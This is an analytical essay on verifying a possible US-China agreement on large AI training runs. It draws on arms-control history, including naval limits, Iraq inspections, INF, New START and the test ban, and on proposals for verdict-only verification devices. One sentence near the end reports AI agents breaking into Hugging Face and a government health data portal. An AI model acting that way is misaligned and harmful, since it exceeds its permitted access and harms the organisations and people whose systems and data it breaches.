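If the left side is larger, no division of the total can satisfy both states, and one of them will break the deal. More access raises the first term if it helps the verifier plan an attack or an arms build-up. In the example, the host could reach a deal if it could safely allow monitoring with a 60 per cent detection rate, but not if it could safely allow only 30 per cent.

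In the model, the two sides always make a deal if monitoring reveals nothing that would help the verifier in a conflict, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a host that cheated would start the same contest that would have happened without a deal, and until then both sides save the cost of arming. An AI verification device that released only a verdict on compliance might create those conditions.

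However, the model treats arming only as an expense, whereas a large training run may also produce a profitable product. Coe and Vaynman say that their model doesn't cover costly restrictions on civilian activity. This omission matters less in the running example than it would under a ban, because the example permits declared threshold runs.

### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could track the construction of ships, which took years and happened in the open. They reached no such agreement on armies and aircraft, which conscription and civilian factories could quickly expand. Inspections in defeated Germany had shown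 that monitoring could work, but Britain didn't want inspectors at home. Its military stocks were so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and inspections would have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for guarding Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted very intrusive inspections if they hadn't endangered the regime. This is hard to establish because Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended.

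The best comparison comes from the talks on intermediate-range missiles, because the states and the weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987. The sensor is an encouraging precedent for a verdict-only device, but it doesn't fully explain the treaty. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

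### Where AI computing fits

The trade-off between monitoring and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* rates 24 military technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets an inspector might see.

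Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states have accepted intrusive inspections. Warships are part of a large industry but are easy to tell apart from civilian ships, so states could check naval limits from outside. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. These include cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology and space systems since 1970. The only agreement they found in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

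They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. This is a forecast, because their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components such as microprocessors. The forecast concerns military AI systems, whose purpose an inspector might discover only by reading the code. Their criteria give a more mixed result for the computing used in training.

| Criterion | AI computing | Effect on verification |
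|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Large clusters are visible from above, but military and civilian ones look alike | Mixed |
| Development | Both use the same chips and factories | Harder |
| Deployment | Companies and armed forces may share sites | Harder |
| Speed of conversion | An operator can switch jobs in seconds | Harder |
| Range of uses | Research, commercial products, intelligence and weapons design | Harder |
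| Cost | Extra uses are cheap, but thirty thousand H100s cost nearly a billion dollars | Mixed |

A treaty on the military use of AI would therefore belong in the dead zone. But the verifier in the running example checks only how large a run was and whether the host declared it, so it doesn't have to tell a military run from a civilian one. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have made secret tank production easier to detect but deprived governments of lorries. A rule on declaring large runs burdens the civilian economy far less. War on the Rocks places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology, which seems right for this rule.

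States can also make the military and civilian versions of a technology easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had distinct designs and launch centres. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to this separation of missiles from space rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments could make an AI treaty more likely by keeping large training clusters separate from secret work.

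### Three inspections or seven

Governments can't determine by measurement how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. War on the Rocks calls both numbers political judgments.

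Suppose that instruments record 100 unexplained tremors in a year and that ten are secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. Even the lower chance might deter a government with much to lose from exposure. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, so compromising on five inspections might not have produced a treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

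Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice when deciding how many sealed records to open or training steps to rerun. Engineers can calculate the chance of detecting a violation for each number, but governments have to decide what chance is high enough.

### The case for a bare verdict

Harack and colleagues describe an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing, which would keep a computation completely private while proving that it followed the rules. They argue that a perfect version would eliminate the trade-off. In the model's terms, it would increase the chance of detection without helping the verifier in a conflict.

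Harack and colleagues acknowledge that no real system will be perfect and propose two approximations. One relies on confidential computing and the other on devices that hash network traffic, and a jointly guarded data centre checks the results of both. Using both methods would give the verifier two independent sources of evidence. The network devices don't need the most advanced chip factories, so rivals could make them together. They think such devices might take only months of focused effort, but say the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are still unknown.

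Coe and Vaynman consider a similar solution, in which a third party sees everything and reports only whether the host is complying. They write that this avoids the trade-off in principle, but the verifier may fear that the third party will keep quiet about cheating, and the host may fear that the verifier's spies have infiltrated the third party. The United States reportedly did infiltrate UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq.

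### Why a host might still refuse

A verification device would replace the third party but raise the same suspicions. Even a device that leaks nothing will not reassure a host whose security officers think there is a one-in-ten chance that it contains a hidden transmitter. In the model, both sides know how much each level of monitoring would expose, but with complex equipment the host can only guess. The verifier may then mistake a compliant host's refusal for evidence of cheating, as American officials did with Iraq.

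Better analysis also lets a rival infer more from permitted reports, including those it stored years earlier. This objection is weaker for a yes-or-no verdict sent on a fixed date, from which an analyst can infer little. But the running example also requires chip inventories and advance notice of threshold runs, and no device can reduce those to a yes or no. Better analysis would also help detect cheating, so the verifier might need less access, but nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

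The host may also fear that the equipment will help foreign intelligence services spy on it. Even if the device is sound, the people who install, guard and repair it can learn the layout of a building and get to know its staff. In Iraq the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The parties could reduce this risk by letting the host install sealed devices and replace broken ones from a jointly inspected stock, but the verifier would then have to rely more on the seals.

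### Filterability

An article in War on the Rocks proposes a requirement called filterability, building on Vaynman's idea that a verifier should have demonstrable control over the information it collects. The equipment and the institution running it would have to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, because a promise to ignore unrelated secrets wouldn't be enough. The host would also have to be able to check what they had collected, kept and passed on.

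Parts of the designs described earlier would help, because the host can compare a tap's hashes with its own copy of the traffic to see what the tap collected, and can see what leaves the building through an outlet it controls. Checking what the equipment has kept is harder, since erasure tests can miss a small encryption key. The host cannot confirm that every copy of information sent abroad has been deleted, so the filtering has to happen before anything leaves.

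Filterability covers only the channels that the treaty creates, so a rival could still combine a verdict with satellite images or a spy's report. Filterability could also help a host cheat, because if the host learned in advance which records the verifier would collect, it would know which ones to falsify. The host should therefore inspect the selection only after committing to its records.

### Refusals that better technology cannot cure

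Before negotiators ask how to share proof without helping spies, both sides must be willing in principle to make a deal, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out. The difference is easier to see if each state's decision in the running example is reduced to a simple sum. A state gains by signing if

w > c + d

where w is the value of being warned about its rival's runs, c is the value of keeping its own runs a surprise, and d is the damage it expects from leaks. Suppose w is 10, c is 4 and d is 8. The state refuses, but would accept if a better device cut d to 1. Now suppose a leading state has a w of 3 and a c of 9. It refuses even if d is zero. A better device can reduce d, and more reliable warnings can raise w, but technology does nothing to reduce c.

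According to War on the Rocks, this second kind of refusal is likely from a leader who believes that being first will bring a lasting, decisive advantage. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that the other side could compensate the leader, for instance with trade concessions. But the leader would have to trust the rival to keep providing them. In the model, the host can hold its rival to the deal by threatening to arm later, but a state that gives up a brief lead in AI may not get another.

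The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, describes AI as an industrial competition over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. That objection doesn't rule out the running example, which sets no cap and relies on chips that inspectors can count. A second paper from the institute (2026) raises the harder problem that hostile states may not want to limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

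A leader may have other reasons to sign. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that states negotiate to disarm, to make war less likely or to gain an advantage, and often pursue several aims at once. A leader whose large training runs are already easy to observe would lose little of its ability to surprise rivals, and might learn a good deal about a more secretive one.

Governments won't always give their real reasons for refusing inspection. To test whether secrecy is the main one, a rival could propose a verdict-only check on an unimportant civilian cluster, where the host has few secrets to lose. A host worried mainly about secrecy should accept, or suggest a check that reveals even less. If it rejects every version and makes no counteroffer, secrecy is probably not the main obstacle.

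Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of the book. A new government might therefore accept a verification device that its predecessor had no use for.

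## How the United States, China and Russia have treated intrusive verification

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a new leader accepting inspections that earlier ones had refused. For four decades, Soviet leaders treated foreign inspectors as spies. Less than three years after taking office, Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory. The United States and China have also accepted some intrusive inspections and refused others. Their choices offer clues to how each would respond to foreign equipment in its data centres.

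### Moscow's reversal

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority with its own inspectors had taken control of nuclear materials. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and discuss inspections later. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries photograph each other's territory from the air, which Nikita Khrushchev dismissed as spying. Khrushchev also had a weakness to hide, because inspectors would have found far fewer Soviet bombers and missiles than many Americans came to believe existed in the following years.

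In September 1986, 18 months after Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union and 34 other states agreed in Stockholm to accept up to three inspections a year of military activities on their territory, with no right of refusal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, allowed much more intrusive inspections. Inspectors counted the missiles at their bases, returned at short notice and watched crews destroy 2,692 of them by mid-1991. Each country also stationed up to 30 inspectors at a factory in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, where they monitored the gates around the clock for 13 years.

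By March 1990 the two sides had agreed in principle on a sensor at the Votkinsk gate but not on how it should operate, so the factory shipped several missiles that month without letting the Americans X-ray them. An AI treaty would need to settle such details before the equipment arrived.

Gorbachev made the change partly because he wanted to cut military spending and remove American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Better instruments made the treaty easier to accept, but he already wanted a deal.

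Even after this reversal, Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to Western teams. In 1992 it admitted that the Soviet Union had run an illegal biological weapons programme, and it agreed with the United States and Britain on mutual visits. Western teams saw several civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams toured Pfizer's drug plants in the United States, but the visits petered out in the mid-1990s.

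### How New START lost its inspections

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the two sides had carried out 328 in total when the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. The United States later wanted to resume, but in August 2022 Russia barred the inspectors, saying that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from getting visas and flights. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused Washington of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and said it was absurd to expect Russia to open such sites to American inspectors.

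The United States responded by withholding its own data. Both governments said they would respect the limits, but the warheads on a missile are much harder to count by satellite than missile silos are. By early 2025 the State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of the previous year, but it had no inspectors to check.

Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's numerical limits for another year, without restoring the inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wants a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

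The inspections had worked for nearly a decade and ended because of a war, not because they were failing. An AI device that sent a verdict every month would not need visas or flights, so it might keep working during a dispute that stopped visits. The host could still unplug it or turn away the technicians who maintain it. The verifier would notice a missing verdict within weeks, but might not be able to find out why.

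Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001 because most of the work was done, although the ban was permanent. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, no inspector had the right to examine it. The United States left the treaty in 2019. A treaty on AI training would need checks for as long as its limit applied, since a state could start a forbidden run at any time.

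Russia is not part of the AI talks between the United States and China. In December 2023 it was one of four states that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold dialogues on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A treaty on large training runs could begin without Russia, which has far fewer advanced chips than the other two countries, but it would still need a rule against moving runs to Russian data centres.

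### American demands abroad and objections at home

The United States has demanded inspections more insistently than any other country, yet it has often limited them on its own soil. It let Soviet inspectors live in Utah, but they monitored only one missile plant, where the American government already controlled much of the work.

Private industry and nuclear laboratories have been harder to open to inspectors. The United States had backed away from its demand for unlimited chemical inspections before the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The law also bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad.

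The United States has treated nuclear inspections similarly. In 2009 it brought into force an agreement giving the IAEA wider access to American sites, but it kept the right to exclude any activity of direct importance to national security. In 2004 the Bush administration concluded that nobody could effectively verify a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. It argued that inspections thorough enough to work could compromise the security of the states that accepted them. The United States had rejected the biological protocol in 2001 on the same reasoning.

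The Senate is a further obstacle, because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, and opponents doubted that the ban could be verified. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts that the Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. They would still need many Republican votes to approve an AI treaty.

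The US government also has little power to inspect its own country's AI laboratories. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before release, so that security agencies can test them for cyber capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that participation is voluntary and many in the industry dislike a secret testing process. The government's main technical evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can only make recommendations. A treaty that admitted foreign inspectors would therefore give them rights that no American agency yet has, and Congress would probably have to create domestic inspection powers first.

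### China and the problem of unequal eyes

China has accepted inspections under treaties that give all members the same rights, but it has objected to arrangements that let a country with better satellites decide whom to accuse.

A 1993 dispute helps explain that objection. The United States claimed that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, China let Saudi inspectors search the ship with American advisers present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals, and the United States refused to apologise.

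China took the same concern into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty negotiations, which ended in 1996. It feared that states with powerful sensors would use their own intelligence to demand inspections that others could not demand in return. It also wanted a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council before any inspection, while the United States wanted an easier rule. They settled on 30 of the council's 51 votes.

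By contrast, challenge inspections of chemical sites go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop them. That takes 31 votes, so 11 states can ensure that an inspection goes ahead by not voting against it. Under the test-ban treaty, 22 states can block an inspection by not voting for it. Neither rule has ever been used. China and the United States have signed the test ban but not ratified it, and it is not yet in force. An AI treaty would need a similar voting rule for managed access if its secretariat had several member states. With only two members, a vote would be pointless, so the treaty would have to grant each side a fixed number of visits.

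China has been more accommodating about chemical inspections. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1997 and has since received several hundred inspections. China had a particular interest in the treaty because it obliges Japan to destroy the chemical shells its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Also in 1997, China agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to limit troops near their borders and to let each other inspect them. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring the wider agreement with the IAEA into force, though its version mainly concerns its nuclear dealings with other countries.

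China refuses to accept limits on its nuclear warheads until the United States and Russia make substantial cuts, Kang reports. The Associated Press puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each. A state with fewer weapons depends more on hiding them, because an enemy that knew where they all were might hope to destroy them in a first strike. China has also used arms-control talks as a bargaining tool, suspending nuclear talks with Washington in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

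This argument only partly applies to AI computing. A country with fewer chips might want to hide how far behind it is, or where it keeps its military clusters. But under the running example, both sides would have to give the same notice of any run above 10^26 operations. As long as American companies have much more computing power, they will probably have to announce more runs than Chinese companies. China would then receive more notices than it gave, which is the opposite of what it feared in the test-ban talks.

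### The H20 and the fear of a remote switch

China's dispute with Nvidia in 2025 shows that a state can regard a verification feature differently when its rival imposes it. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, for sale in China under American export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April and allowed it again in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip.

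The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location. It also claimed that American experts had said the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

Beijing had commercial reasons to encourage suspicion, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and has continued to favour its own suppliers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200, a faster chip that Nvidia may sell to China under licence, had attracted few Chinese orders, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. But the security concern also had some basis, because Scher and Thiergart's method of locating a chip, by measuring how quickly it responds to servers, is the kind of feature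 Congress had been discussing. China would see this method as surveillance if it served American export controls, but might accept it if Chinese servers could locate American chips in the same way.

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a treaty that relies on the other's attestation keys. The United States has already barred new Huawei telecoms equipment on security grounds. Simple taps on network cables would avoid part of this problem, because each country could make its own. China is also turning to its own chips, so verifiers will need methods that work on more than one maker's hardware.

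### What governments said about AI by December 2026

The present talks have a short, interrupted history. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and the first took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). That November, the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, since the diplomats who ran the channel had neither technical expertise nor authority over advanced models.

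Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks, and their Washington summit in September added the channel for reporting incidents. CCTV reported in early October that Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said he understood the channel was already operating. Berkowitz noted at the time of the agreement that it was unclear which types of incident would be reported or what a notification would contain. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

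On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help engineers agree on what a test should measure, but it would not give either country a right to test the other's models.

Six days later the US Commerce Department issued its new chip rule. The rule closes a loophole by stopping Chinese developers from renting American computing power in data centres abroad, and it requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, according to Rhodium Group. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. On 23 November the Commerce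 Department placed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The case shows that a national chip inventory could easily miss machines that a country's companies use but do not own.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, between those two measures. Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Interfax-Ukraine reports that Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, or anything that could control or restrain it. He also said that AI had some bad elements and needed careful management.

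Taken literally, Trump's words would rule out a limit on training and probably an international secretariat. They less clearly rule out a bilateral duty to declare large training runs in advance, because that would not stop either side from building larger models. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Trump proposed using AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons, but he did not propose checking how countries develop AI.

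The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions. Beijing and Washington could both agree to these words without giving anyone access to their command systems.

No official text published by early December 2026 is known to mention verifying either country's AI work. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) says the September arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. It describes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make a rival's behaviour less opaque.

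Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They had to settle trade because their truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Asia Society expects the AI dialogue to produce limited measures, such as technical exchanges on cyber and biological risks, rather than an arms-control treaty. It expects these measures to take at least one or two years. It adds that China, like the United States, has no body with both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results.

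### Experts go further than their governments

Researchers from both countries have started to discuss the subject that official statements avoid. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises international work on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere. The paper examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that another party can check, and divides the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. The paper commits neither government to anything, but Chinese officials are more likely to consider a method that Chinese experts helped to choose.

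In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Tsinghua University scholar Dong Ting (2026) argues for verification from a Chinese viewpoint. Dong objects that American institutions write the standards for judging American models, and that terms such as "responsible scaling" have also served as tools of industrial policy, but concedes that a Chinese safety pledge without outside checks offers Washington little reassurance. Dong proposes verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed", with cryptography to protect weights and trade secrets, and argues that governments need not wait for political trust, since Cold War inspections began without it.

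That is close to what Western technical proposals recommend, although Dong mainly discusses tests of what models can do. Such tests require more access than checking a limit on the size of training runs. Dong also does not specify who would choose the test questions or where the models would run, the first things a Chinese security agency would ask about.

Other unofficial proposals focus more on crisis management. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit bans on AI systems that autonomously decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase for very different degrees of autonomy. The reported understanding in Shenzhen has this weakness. Neither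 government has endorsed the proposals. In the United States, the Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use the official dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly with China.

### Pressure, pacing and the American lead

Experts disagree about what would persuade each government to go further. Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China, and to give up the threat in exchange for a deal that binds both countries.

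Rhodium Group's estimates help show how strong such a threat would be. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the amount available to Chinese companies under two American policies.

| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access to American computing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
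| Enforce strict controls and end H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chip factories do badly, strict controls more than triple the American advantage in 2030, and China would gain much if they were lifted. If the factories do well, the choice of policy only moves that advantage between three times and five. The threat of strict controls is therefore strongest in the next year or two, and Chinese leaders who believe in their own chip industry may prefer to wait.

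Pressing a state to accept verification can also make it trust the verification less. In the sum used earlier, a state signs if the value of warning exceeds the value of surprise plus the expected damage from leaks. Suppose these are 10, 4 and 8 for China. It refuses, because 10 is less than 12. A threat worth 4 would raise the 10 to 14, and China would sign. But if the same threat convinced Chinese officials that American equipment was a weapon, and raised the expected damage from 8 to 11, the total against signing would be 15 and China would still refuse. The H20 dispute suggests that this effect is real, though nobody can quantify it.

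Dario Amodei's essays on "pacing" AI development have shaped the argument in the United States. He wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. Rhodium Group links his second essay to the case for speed limits on the most advanced AI development. It adds that on this view the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, which is also an argument for strict chip controls.

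A verified agreement would loosen that constraint, because a rival that was demonstrably slowing down could not overtake the United States. But an American government that relied on its lead might see less need for an agreement. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. If she is right that the anxiety is largely psychological, chip controls alone will never make Washington feel safe enough to negotiate.

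ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether the United States needs China's agreement to slow down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the United States might keep much of its lead. This weakens the argument that any American restraint must wait for a treaty. But slowing down without a treaty would not provide the advance warning that the running example is meant to give, because China would not have to declare anything.

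### Warnings, accidents and small experiments

A serious incident could change governments' positions on intrusive verification faster than pressure would, and the Cold War gives some idea of what would follow. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had a working direct communications link. They also signed the partial test ban, which did not require inspections. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 led within five months to an international convention requiring states to give early notice of such accidents. In both cases governments quickly agreed to communicate in an emergency, but neither event directly opened a military site to inspection.

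AI has already caused smaller scares. CCTV relayed a CNN report that an American military AI tool had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that officers caught the mistake just before acting on it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Australian officials, a government health data portal. These incidents helped lead to the alert channel. A worse one might make both governments want notice before a dangerous system exists, though an accident in one country could also make its leaders hide the details from the other.

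Small joint experiments require less of either government. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held the Joint Verification Experiment, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites as evidence that rivals can develop verification methods together. Each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the strength of the explosion. They used distant seismometers and a cable buried near the device, calculating the strength from how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. The experiment addressed doubts about a treaty the two countries had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty came into force in 1990, with new measurement rules.

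An equivalent for AI could use a small training run with public data and no military value. Each country would run it on its own chips, and a jointly designed device would check whether the total computation exceeded a limit that only the organisers knew. In some trials, the run would secretly exceed the limit. Engineers could then count the missed violations and false alarms, and security officers could look for leaks without risking real secrets.

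*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) concludes that verification is one of the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. It judges possible projects by whether they would spread dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends starting early with an incomplete verification system, so that governments can close its gaps quickly if they later want a stricter agreement.

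In the mid-1990s, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together on arms-control verification and the protection of nuclear material. In 1998 they demonstrated equipment at an institute near Beijing. The programme ended the following year, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American nuclear weapons designs.
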